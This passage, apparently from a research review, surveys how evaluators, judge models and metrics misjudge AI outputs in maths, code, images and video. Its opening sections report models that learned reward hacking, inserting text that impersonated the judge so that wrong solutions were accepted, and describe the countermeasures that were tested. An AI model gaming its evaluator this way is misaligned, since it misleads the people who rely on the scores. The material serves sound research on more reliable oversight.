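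An evaluator can overstate a model's accuracy by no more than the model's error rate. When the models could reason at length and got 76–88% of answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Evaluators are most at risk of being misled on problems near the limit of what a model can do. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, reward hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

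Larger models show the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

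Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic. The same model, in a separate role, argued against each solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and mostly stayed near that level. The critic had to be limited to 150 words because otherwise it won almost every exchange by writing at length.

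To fix this, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, whereas it had still accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the answer independently. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a test on code, the same method made a weaker judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

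A third approach is to give the judge some correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward from the judge kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

### Selecting from many attempts

A model can become more misleading without further training if someone generates many outputs and keeps one that passes evaluation. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and the evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of its attempts. The evaluator looks strict on any single attempt, but if the model makes 32 independent attempts, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%.

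If the model sometimes succeeds, there may be correct attempts to choose from too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system makes N independent attempts and picks at random among those the evaluator accepts:

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In this formula, a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the result approaches a ÷ s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and never exceeds it. The table assumes the evaluator accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones.

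| Chance that an attempt is correct | Attempts | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 20% | 32 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 32 | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 0% | 32 | 0% | 81% | 19% |

Extra attempts don't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong on any one problem, but they raise it across a mixed set of problems, because a growing share of the accepted answers comes from hard problems. If half the problems are the 20% kind and half are impossible for the model, a third of the submitted answers are wrong with one attempt and 55% are wrong with 32.

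Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that maths solutions accepted by an automatic verifier were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to get one accepted. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge model, judged only 12.6% of that last group wrong. Developers often train models on accepted solutions, so sampling many attempts per problem can feed these errors back into training.

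In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that generate programs until one passes a limited set of tests. The programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and some models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt however many attempts they made. When the harm from wrong programs was counted, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if the attempts themselves were free. If the harm from a wrong program outweighs the benefit of a correct one, the best number can be zero.

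Zhou saw the effect when Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs and judged them, and the system kept one that the model favored. With one candidate per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Correlated attempts and judgments

The 81% figure assumes independent attempts. At the other extreme, a model might write the same wrong answer 32 times, and an evaluator that always gives the same verdict on it would accept all 32 or none. If such an answer passes on 5% of problems, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 5%. If the 32 attempts include only eight different answers, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of a false acceptance is about 34%.

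Correlation also makes a correct answer harder to find. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. With the measured success rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 5% of wrong answers, and a system requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, the system accepts 0.25% of wrong answers, and the chance that it accepts at least one of 32 wrong answers is about 8%, down from 81% with one judge. If the same wrong answers mislead both judges, the chance stays at 81%.

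Judge models are often misled by the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same procedure cut that rate by a quarter. Whether a majority vote helps therefore depends on how errors are shared among the judges.

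*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on this for a panel of nine. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### Rewards that check correctness

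When the reward depends on whether an answer is right, the same kind of optimisation improves accuracy. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with an answer checker in place of the judge. Its accuracy on new problems rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 77.3%, the highest of all their methods. Zhou also replaced the judge's verdict with a check of the final answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's grading became no more generous.

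A reward that accepts some wrong programs may do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same programming tasks with two rewards. One used each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests. After 400 steps, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on new tasks, and Zhang ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

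The share of wrong programs that earned a reward also did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of error. Two other small models gave similar results. These findings do not contradict Wen and colleagues' programming result, because Zhang measured correctness and did not ask people whether the wrong programs had become more convincing. Longer training or larger models might give different results.

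A check of the final answer doesn't test the steps that led to it, so a solution can reach the right number through a false step and still earn the full reward, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Rao and colleagues warn that heavy sampling favours such lucky guesses. A proof checker tests every step, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as an evaluator with no false acceptances. If that holds, the chance of accepting an invalid proof in 32 attempts is 1 − 1^32 = 0, and more attempts would not raise it.

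## What do realistic images get wrong, and what detects it?

No program checks every relation in a picture the way a proof checker checks every step of a proof. Researchers usually score image models with metrics that compare numerical summaries of images, and these summaries can leave out details such as where the light comes from.

### What image metrics compute

The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It runs each image through Inception-V3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and takes 2,048 numbers, called features, from inside the network. It then compares the statistics of the two sets:

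FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 3, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2, where a lower distance is better.

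FID compares the means and covariances of image features extracted by a neural network. It can detect a wrong shadow only if those features reflect the error, and a network can recognise a chair without tracking which way its shadow falls. Even features that recorded geometry perfectly might not be enough, because means and covariances describe features only singly and in pairs. Suppose three features each equal +1 or −1, and an image is consistent only if their product is +1. Four combinations are consistent and four are not. If one set contains the four consistent combinations in equal numbers and another contains the four inconsistent ones in equal numbers, then in both sets every feature averages 0 and no two features are correlated. The FID between the two sets is therefore 0, even though every image in the second set is inconsistent.

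CLIP-based scores measure how well a single image matches its caption. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The caption "a sunlit room with two chairs" fits an image equally well whichever direction the shadows point.

CLIP does badly even when the captions describe the physics. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, rendered scenes in a correct version and ten flawed ones, with errors such as a missing reflection or a shadow in the wrong direction. They had CLIP choose the best of eleven descriptions for each image. It classified 90% of the flawed images as correct, but only 45% of the correct ones.

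In 2023, the main complaint about FID was that it disagreed with people. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected 207,000 judgments from over 1,000 paid participants, who tried to tell real images from the output of 41 models. No existing metric correlated strongly with how often participants were wrong. Diffusion models produced the most convincing images on three of four datasets, but FID often favoured generative adversarial networks, an older type of model. In pictures of faces, the regions that most affected FID were usually outside the face.

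Stein and colleagues largely fixed the disagreement by replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without category labels. But they treated human judgments of realism as the truth, so their fix makes the metric better at measuring surface plausibility without making it a test of geometry.

### Three tests for a single picture

Perspective gives an exact test. Put a camera at the origin and the picture plane at distance f in front of it, so that a point (X, Y, Z) appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z). An edge that starts at (a, b, c) and runs in the direction (p, q, r) passes through the points

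(f(a + tp)/(c + tr), f(b + tq)/(c + tr))

as t increases. For large t, these approach (fp/r, fq/r), which depends on the edge's direction but not on where it starts. Edges that are parallel in the scene therefore point towards a single *vanishing point* in the picture. The exception is r = 0, when the edges run parallel to the picture plane and stay parallel in the picture.

Suppose a generated picture shows the side of a building with three edges that should be parallel. Coordinates are in pixels, measured to the right and upward.

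| Edge | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Roofline | (0, 600) | (400, 500) |
| Window sills | (0, 300) | (400, 300) |
| Base of the wall | (0, 100) | (400, 180) |

The roofline has height 600 − 0.25x, so it meets the line of the sills at (1200, 300). The base has height 100 + 0.2x, so at x = 1200 its height is 340, 40 pixels above that point. It crosses the sills at (1000, 300) and the roofline at about (1111, 322). The three lines should meet at one vanishing point, but each pair crosses at a different point.

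The error in the picture is small. If the base ended at (400, 167) instead of (400, 180), all three lines would meet at one point. Misjudging the height of each endpoint by up to 2 pixels could not explain the mismatch, but misjudging it by 3 pixels could. The test needs at least three edges, because any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere.

The shadow test, which exposed DALL·E 2's cubes, works because the light, a point on an object and that point's shadow lie on one straight line. A camera keeps straight lines straight, so the lines drawn through each point and its shadow in a correct picture meet at the image of the light. Comparing shadow directions by eye is less reliable because perspective can make correct shadows from a single sun run in different directions.

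The lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are all perpendicular to the glass, so they are parallel in the scene. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* explains that these lines must therefore meet at one point in the picture.

A genuine photograph can fail these tests if the lens bends straight lines or a second lamp casts some of the shadows. The tests can also miss errors, such as a shadow that points the right way but has the wrong shape. Someone also has to match each point on an object with its shadow or reflection, which is easy for the corner of a box but hard for a tree.

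### Classifiers that see only geometry

Drawing lines by hand is slow, so Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether geometry alone separates generated images from real ones across large collections. An ordinary pixel classifier might succeed by detecting faint traces of texture or colour, so they first trained one on real photographs and images from Kandinsky 3, then set aside the test images that it misclassified or could not classify confidently.

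Three other classifiers received only information derived from each image, not its pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used the straight line segments in the image, and the third used an estimate of how each part of the image is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

The results are given as area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. On images where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best geometric classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor ones. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's images also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on those from DeepFloyd. The shadow classifier detected a generated picture in which two chairs cast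 shadows from different lights, while the perspective classifier classified it as real.

Sarkar and colleagues found that the geometry of generated images differed from that of real ones on average, which doesn't mean that every generated image broke a rule. A classifier could also tell real and generated images apart if generated rooms simply had fewer lines or more frontal views, and the study found that simple statistics of the geometric features were enough to beat guessing. Heat maps of what influenced the classifiers often highlighted real errors, such as conflicting shadows, but these were selected examples.

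No people judged the images, so the study also does not show whether people would be misled by images that a pixel classifier fails to detect, or would notice anything wrong in those that a geometric classifier detects.

### How newer image models do

Hand measurements found many errors in images from 2024. Amped Software's *New research on shadows and reflections presented at WIFS 2024* (2025) reports that shadows were inconsistent in 16 of the 40 Midjourney images that contained them, and reflections in 4 of 10. DALL·E and Fooocus did worse. *ControlVP* (2025) shows buildings whose parallel edges point to several vanishing points instead of one, in images from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

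Newer models are not clearly better at getting the direction of light right. Giroux and colleagues measured it on grey spheres painted by 16 models. The most accurate model dated from November 2024, although the test included later ones such as FLUX.2 and Nano Banana 2. Neither larger models nor closed ones did better than the best open ones. Excluding the three worst models, the median error averaged about 12 degrees when the light came from the front and 42 degrees when it came from above and behind. The models tended to paint the spheres as if the light were closer to the camera's side than it was.

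Newer models do well on a coarser test. Morita and colleagues removed an object's shadow from real photographs and had image models redraw it without telling them its direction. A vision-language model then classified the new shadow as pointing left, right or down. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 79.7%, Gemini 3 Pro Image 79.0% and gpt-image-2 73.4%, where guessing would score 33%. The vision-language model may have misread some shadows, since three human annotators judged FLUX.1 Kontext's direction correct in 85.9% of scenes. People who had to infer the missing direction themselves scored 85.7%.

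Reflections remain difficult, at least in unusual scenes. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026) asks for a street in which only the front half of a bicycle is directly visible, while a puddle reflects the whole bicycle and its rider. Seedream drew it correctly, but GPT-Image-2 failed. *MirrorVerse* (Dhiman, Shah and Babu, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux struggled even with single objects, such as a mug in front of a mirror. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) proposes an automatic score that checks reflections by matching points on objects with points in the mirror, which could allow larger comparisons.

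None of these results covers the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which both appear in Meow Apps' *AI image model comparison* (2026).

### What people notice

*Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven online experiments with computer-generated city scenes. In the first, 102 people judged whether a lamppost's shadow was consistent with the other shadows in the scene. They were shown which lamppost to judge, were told to assume a single light source, and had no time limit. They still accepted 54% of the wrong shadows, along with 75% of the correct ones. A participant's acceptance of a shadow therefore raised the odds that it was correct by a factor of only about 1.4 (75 ÷ 54).

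Three other experiments moved the reflection of a street sign. The size of the error is the angle between the reflection's direction and the direction required by the scene's vanishing point.

| Average error in the reflection | Correct reflections accepted | Wrong reflections rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 42% | 58% | 50% |
| 2.4° | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| 3.5° | 72% | 75% | 73% |

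People noticed larger errors more easily, but the 1° scenes also had a vanishing point much farther outside the picture, so the angle does not explain the whole difference. When people could rotate the lamppost's shadow to where they thought it belonged, they put it within 10° of the right position only 51% of the time.

People did better on Morita and colleagues' mirrored shadows, scoring 92.6%. Mirroring changed the shadow's direction by a median of 153 degrees, and the size of these errors probably explains much of the gap. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo that found the same pattern. People were almost always right when shadows ran in opposite directions, but close to chance when the two lights were on the same side of the room.

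Giroux and colleagues suggest that people would miss most of the errors on the painted spheres. They base this on earlier studies of real objects in complex scenes, which put the threshold for noticing inconsistent lighting at about 30 to 40 degrees. That threshold is a rough guide, since those studies used other objects and few scenes. Nightingale and colleagues also suggest that people may not know how to use the geometric information in a picture. A person with a ruler and the line test could do much better than these participants.

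### What judge models notice

The best judge model scored 63.0% on Morita and colleagues' side-by-side test, and further tests help explain why the score was not higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified whether a visible shadow pointed left or right 92.4% of the time. With the shadow removed, it correctly inferred the direction from the rest of the scene only 50.8% of the time, choosing from three options. Open models scored 80% on average at telling a picture with a shadow from one without it, but 51% when both pictures had shadows and one pointed the wrong way. Most of the judges seem to check whether a shadow exists without checking whether it fits the light.

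Two judges with similar scores can also make opposite errors. Shown one picture at a time, GPT-5 called the shadow consistent in 92% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called it inconsistent in 77%. Both scored about 52%, so GPT-5's errors were mostly accepting inconsistent shadows, and Gemini's were mostly rejecting consistent ones.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 could detect a wider range of planted errors. They took images generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image, had the same model add a specific fault, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, and had people check the result. When a judge scored images one at a time, it was counted as missing a fault if its score did not change. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the faults, and physical plausibility was among their weak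 areas. They sometimes described a fault in their written reasons without lowering the score. The judges did best when they compared the original and edited images side by side.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help in either study. Asking the judge more specific questions may help more. In *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), an image-editing benchmark, people mark the region where the physical evidence should appear, such as a mirror, and the judge answers yes-or-no questions about that region. Pu and colleagues report that these answers agree well with human assessments.

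Morita and colleagues also helped judges by using what image models have learned about light. The judge has FLUX.1 Kontext draw the missing shadow, then picks whichever of the two candidate pictures matches the drawing. This raised the average accuracy of the open judges from 51.4% to 73.5%, and that of Gemma 4 31B from 50.3% to 89.6%, close to the human score of 90.9%. The wrong pictures in this test were real photographs with only the object and its shadow mirrored. If FLUX.1 Kontext had generated them, it might have repeated its mistake when drawing the shadow, and the judge would have accepted the wrong picture.

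A judge trained on examples of errors can do much worse when the same types of error are produced differently. Esfahani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on their rendered scenes. On new scenes with the same kinds of error, it caught 99.6% of the flawed images and wrongly rejected 14.2% of the correct ones. They then changed how they produced each type of error. A wrong shadow, for example, can come from moving the light or from pasting in a shadow from another rendering. The judge's score for naming the error, which averages over all the categories and counts both misses and false alarms, fell from 64.0% to 40.8%. The judge had evidently learned, in part, to recognize how the training errors were made, and generative models don't make errors in either of those ways.

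### Diagrams

A scientific diagram conveys its meaning through labels and arrows, so one wrong connection can make a polished picture false. *CAGE* (2026) tested three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on 400 prompts for educational diagrams. On average, fewer than 19% of labels exactly matched the requested text, and in chemistry 8.2% did. Some labels were missing, invented or far from the part they named.

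These are older models, and spelling has improved a lot. In Meow Apps' informal comparison from December 2026, only one model still got words wrong. But correct labels don't guarantee correct relations. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) lists reversed arrows and inhibition drawn as activation among the failures to look for in diagrams of cell signalling. A diagram with either fault could have every protein spelled correctly and still show the opposite of the real biology, without the garbled text that would alert a reader to a problem.

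Checking the relations requires comparing them with the intended structure. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) converts a generated diagram back into a list of nodes and connections so that a program can compare it with the original. The conversion introduces some errors. If it misses a small subscript or a vertical label, it may drop a node. The benchmark may then count that node's connections as wrong and reject a correct diagram.

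## Do viewers and judge models notice physical errors in generated video?

Every frame of a video can look right even when the sequence is impossible. For example, ice may grow as it melts. Physion-Eval (Zhang et al., March 2026) measured how often such errors occur and who notices them.

The study started with 2,486 real clips, each showing one clear physical process. Of these, 1,734 are third-person clips covering 17 phenomena in motion, heat and optics, and 752 are first-person clips of people working in kitchens. Five video models (Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast) then generated their own versions from each clip's first frame and a caption.

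Ninety trained annotators with science or engineering degrees then searched the generated clips for glitches, meaning visible violations of physics. Two annotators checked each clip independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. They found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. The third-person rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. Wan 2.2 had the second-highest third-person rate (90.3%) but the lowest first-person rate (83.5%).

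Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose scenes with visible physical interactions, so ordinary videos may have fewer glitches. A clip also counts as a failure if it has even one minor glitch. The most common glitch was an abrupt change in an object's texture or fine detail. In many first-person clips, objects also appeared, vanished or duplicated without a cause.

### What untrained viewers notice

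Sixteen untrained viewers watched a random mix of real and generated clips, half of each, and judged whether each clip looked physically realistic. They made over 12,000 judgments. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of the same scene. The study's measure, J, compares how often viewers accepted the two kinds of clip:

J = share of real clips called realistic − share of generated clips called realistic

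If viewers call 85% of real clips and 55% of generated ones realistic, J is the difference, 30%. An evaluator that accepts everything or guesses gets 0. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, the share of correct verdicts is (1 + J) ÷ 2, so a J of 30% means 65% are correct. Ten judge models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, answered the same question.

| | Third-person clips | First-person clips |
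|---|---|---|
| Viewers, J | 24.9% to 37.1% | 48.4% to 61.8% |
| Viewers, correct verdicts | 62% to 69% | 74% to 81% |
| Best judge model, J | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| Best judge model, correct verdicts | 60% | 55% |

The ranges for viewers cover the five video models. The judge models' main error was accepting flawed clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the glitches in more than 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the flawed first-person clips.

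For this test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,500 real clips and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions had clear glitches, so these figures are weak evidence about subtle errors. Viewers still missed many of the glitches, and both viewers and judge models would probably do worse on errors that are harder to see.

J also doesn't indicate why someone rejected a clip. A viewer who thinks the textures look synthetic raises J as much as one who sees a cup pass through a table. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by trimming the clips to similar lengths and removing the first 20 frames, where generated video often has telltale flaws.

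In third-person clips, viewers were best at detecting errors in the motion of rigid objects and the bending of soft ones, and worse with optics and heat. In first-person clips, they did best when things broke, deformed or mixed, and worse with fluids, friction and heat. Some of this difference may arise because the video models make more obvious mistakes in some kinds of scene than in others.

Showing the judges more frames did not help much. On Kling 2.5's third-person clips, Gemini 3.0 Pro's J fell from 13.7% to 8.1% when it received ten frames per second instead of one. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason at length before answering raised its J by 2 points at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes images may not capture brief visual details, in which case further reasoning in words would help little.

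A judge model can correctly reject a clip for a made-up reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the clip in which melting ice grows, but it blamed a shadow artifact that does not exist. J would count such a verdict as a success because it records only whether the judge rejected the clip.

### Rating one law at a time

Calling a video "unrealistic" doesn't identify which physical law it breaks. In PhyGround (May 2026), Lin and colleagues had people rate videos separately on 13 laws. Six concern solid objects: gravity, inertia, momentum, collisions, material properties, and the rule that solids don't pass through each other. Five concern fluids, including buoyancy and whether liquid appears or disappears. The other two concern reflections and shadows.

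Eight video models each generated a clip for each of 250 prompts, starting from a given first frame. Every prompt includes the expected outcome. One original prompt, for example, described only a ball rolling across a table, so Lin and colleagues added that it reaches the edge, falls off and bounces on the floor. Without that addition, a clip could match the prompt with the ball still on the table, and the model would not be tested on the harder physics of the fall and bounce.

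Annotators scored each clip from 1 to 5 on the two to four physical laws that applied to it, and on three general qualities, such as whether objects keep their shape. Wan2.2-27B-A14B and Veo 3.1 tied for the best overall score, 3.28, but Veo 3.1 scored higher on fluids (3.65 to 3.18) and Wan scored higher on solid objects (3.23 to 3.12). The overall score therefore doesn't show which of the two is better for a video of water pouring.

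Lin and colleagues recruited 459 annotators and tried to keep them attentive. Each rated about 13 videos on a desktop computer, in random order, after working through scored examples. Even so, the researchers discarded the ratings of 107 annotators, nearly a quarter. Some had given every video the same score or submitted ratings without playing the videos.

The remaining ratings give a stable ranking of the video models. When Lin and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves, the halves ranked the eight models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. However, two annotators agreed on which of two videos was better only 73% of the time, excluding ties. A ranking can be reliable even when the score of a single video is not, because averaging over 250 videos cancels much of the disagreement.

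### A judge with low average bias

Lin and colleagues also used the ratings to train a judge model, PhyJudge-9B. For each law, the judge receives two or three sub-questions about visible signs, such as whether liquid disappears into nothing. Lin and colleagues did not show these questions to the human annotators because they worried that a checklist would make the scoring mechanical.

The sub-questions helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average score it gave for fluids rose from 1.86 to 3.29, close to the human average of 3.57. But the same questions moved the scores of two Qwen3.5 judges further from the human averages in all three areas of physics.

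Lin and colleagues compared the judges by their relative bias:

relative bias = |judge's average score − people's average score| ÷ people's average score

PhyJudge-9B had a bias of 3.3% on clips from Veo 3.1, which were left out of its training, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures combine the biases calculated for each criterion.

A judge can have a low bias and still score individual videos incorrectly. Suppose people give one video a 1 and another a 5, and the judge gives them a 5 and a 1. Both averages are 3, so the bias is zero, although each of the judge's scores is off by 4 points. An evaluator that watched no videos and gave the Veo 3.1 clips the average human scores of the other seven video models would have a bias of roughly 15%, slightly lower than Gemini's.

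PhyJudge-9B's errors appear even in an example that Lin and colleagues chose to illustrate its agreement with people. In a Veo 3.1 clip of a chef pouring and stirring a liquid, people and the judge both gave the flow a 5. But people gave the liquid's behavior when it hit a surface an average of 4, while PhyJudge-9B gave it a 1.

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested PhyJudge-9B on single videos. People scored 800 generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects, and the study compared each judge's physics scores with the human scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

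| Judge | Correlation with people | Gave the same score as people | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 31.4% | 1.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.451 | 29.6% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 33.4% | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 33.9% | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 24.5% | 1.95 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 43.4% | 0.81 |

PhyJudge-9B's large advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro disappears here. Random guessing would match people's scores 20% of the time, so neither judge does much better than chance on exact scores. Random guesses from 1 to 5 would have an average squared error of 3.35, which is 2 more than the error from always answering 3. A judge that gave every video a 3 would therefore have an error of 1.35, lower than both PhyJudge-9B's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though it couldn't tell a better video from a worse one.

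The test put PhyJudge-9B at a disadvantage, since Lin and colleagues had not trained it for videos of robots at work. It might match people more often on everyday scenes like those in PhyGround. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the general-purpose judges at ranking videos, but it gave the same score as people less than a quarter of the time, so a single measure isn't enough to evaluate a judge.

RoboJudge-9B had the advantage of training on about 12,000 similar videos, scored by the same group of annotators. When Ma and colleagues tested it on Physion-Eval, its J was only 9.3%, up from 5.6% before training. The training helped somewhat on other videos, but the model still did far worse than untrained viewers.

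### How rating schemes hide violations

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark designed differently from PhyGround, tested seven video models on prompts about 197 actions, many of them from sport. Three annotators from a pool of twelve gave each video an overall physics score from 1 to 5. They also marked a few specific rules, such as that a thrown ball should come down, as followed, violated or impossible to determine.

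VideoPhy-2 uses binary labels for individual physical rules and a graded score for the overall video, so Lin and colleagues' criticism that its scale is binary applies only to the rule labels. Those labels don't show severity, so a ball that drifts slightly off course and a ball that flies up into the sky both count as one violation. An overall score of 3 could mean a small error in everything or a serious error in one thing. Having both measures helps, since the rule labels showed that videos broke about 40% of the rules on conservation of mass and momentum, but under 20% of those on reflection and buoyancy.

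The overall physics scores were almost uncorrelated with how attractive a video was (0.09) or how much motion it contained (0.002). Judging videos by their attractiveness would therefore reveal very little about their physics.

Instructions also affect what annotators can notice. Bansal and colleagues hid the prompt from people judging the physics, so that a video's failure to follow the prompt would not lower its physics score. This was a sensible precaution, because crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors. But annotators who don't know what should have happened may give a high physics score to a video in which nothing happens.

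In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote a rubric for each of 245 captions before anyone saw a video. Each rubric lists the events to look for and the signs of a violation. For example, one caption says that someone turns a key switch and a lamp lights. If nobody turns the key in the video, the lamp's response counts as "not shown" rather than as a pass.

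Ten video models generated clips from captions, and 25.0% of the clips never showed the event described. Earlier rating schemes tend to give such clips high physics scores because nothing in them contradicts physics. Under those schemes, Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would have the second-best physics score of the ten models, ahead of Veo 3.1. But only 6.7% of its clips both followed the caption and obeyed physics, which ranked it eighth on that combined measure.

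The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. By Lin and colleagues' count, each VideoPhy-2 annotator labelled about 1,700 videos, compared with about 13 in PhyGround. Tired annotators may stop looking closely or give every criterion the same score. But Bansal and colleagues report 75–80% agreement between VideoPhy-2 annotators, no lower than PhyGround's 73%. These figures don't show how much the workload mattered, because the studies asked different questions and tired annotators can also agree by missing the same errors.

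### Newer video models and judges

In the newest results, from Chen and colleagues (November 2026), the best model was Seedance 2.5, with 44.2% of its clips both following the caption and obeying physics. Veo 3.1 came second with 36.2%, and the best open model, HunyuanVideo-1.5-8B, scored 14.9%. In VideoPhy-2, the best model of early 2025 scored 32.6% on a similar measure, but the prompts and scoring rules were different, so we can't tell from the two figures how much video models improved.

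Many of the failed clips did not show everything the caption described. Among clips that showed the full event, 74.1% had acceptable physics. The remaining errors could be basic. In one clip, a finger presses the button on a toy fire engine 2.3 seconds in, but the roof lights are on from the first frame. Any single frame looks fine, because the error is that the effect comes before its cause.

Newer judges still have trouble with physics. The physics scores of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model, correlated only 0.31 with people's, while its scores for how well a clip followed its caption correlated 0.60. When given one clip that people passed on physics and one that they failed, Gemini scored the passing clip higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller judge that Chen and colleagues trained for the task did about as well.

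Specialised judges tend to do worse on videos that differ from their training videos. The correlation between the VideoPhy-2 judge's physics scores and people's was 0.37 on new VideoPhy-2 prompts, 0.23 in Chen and colleagues' test, and 0.15 on Ma and colleagues' robot and hand videos.

Chen and colleagues' human labels have limits too. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed a verdict for every rubric item, and the people who checked each verdict against the video may have accepted some of the agent's mistakes. The rubric also counts only the violations it lists, so a clip with an unlisted error can still get full marks.

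### Are people a sound standard?

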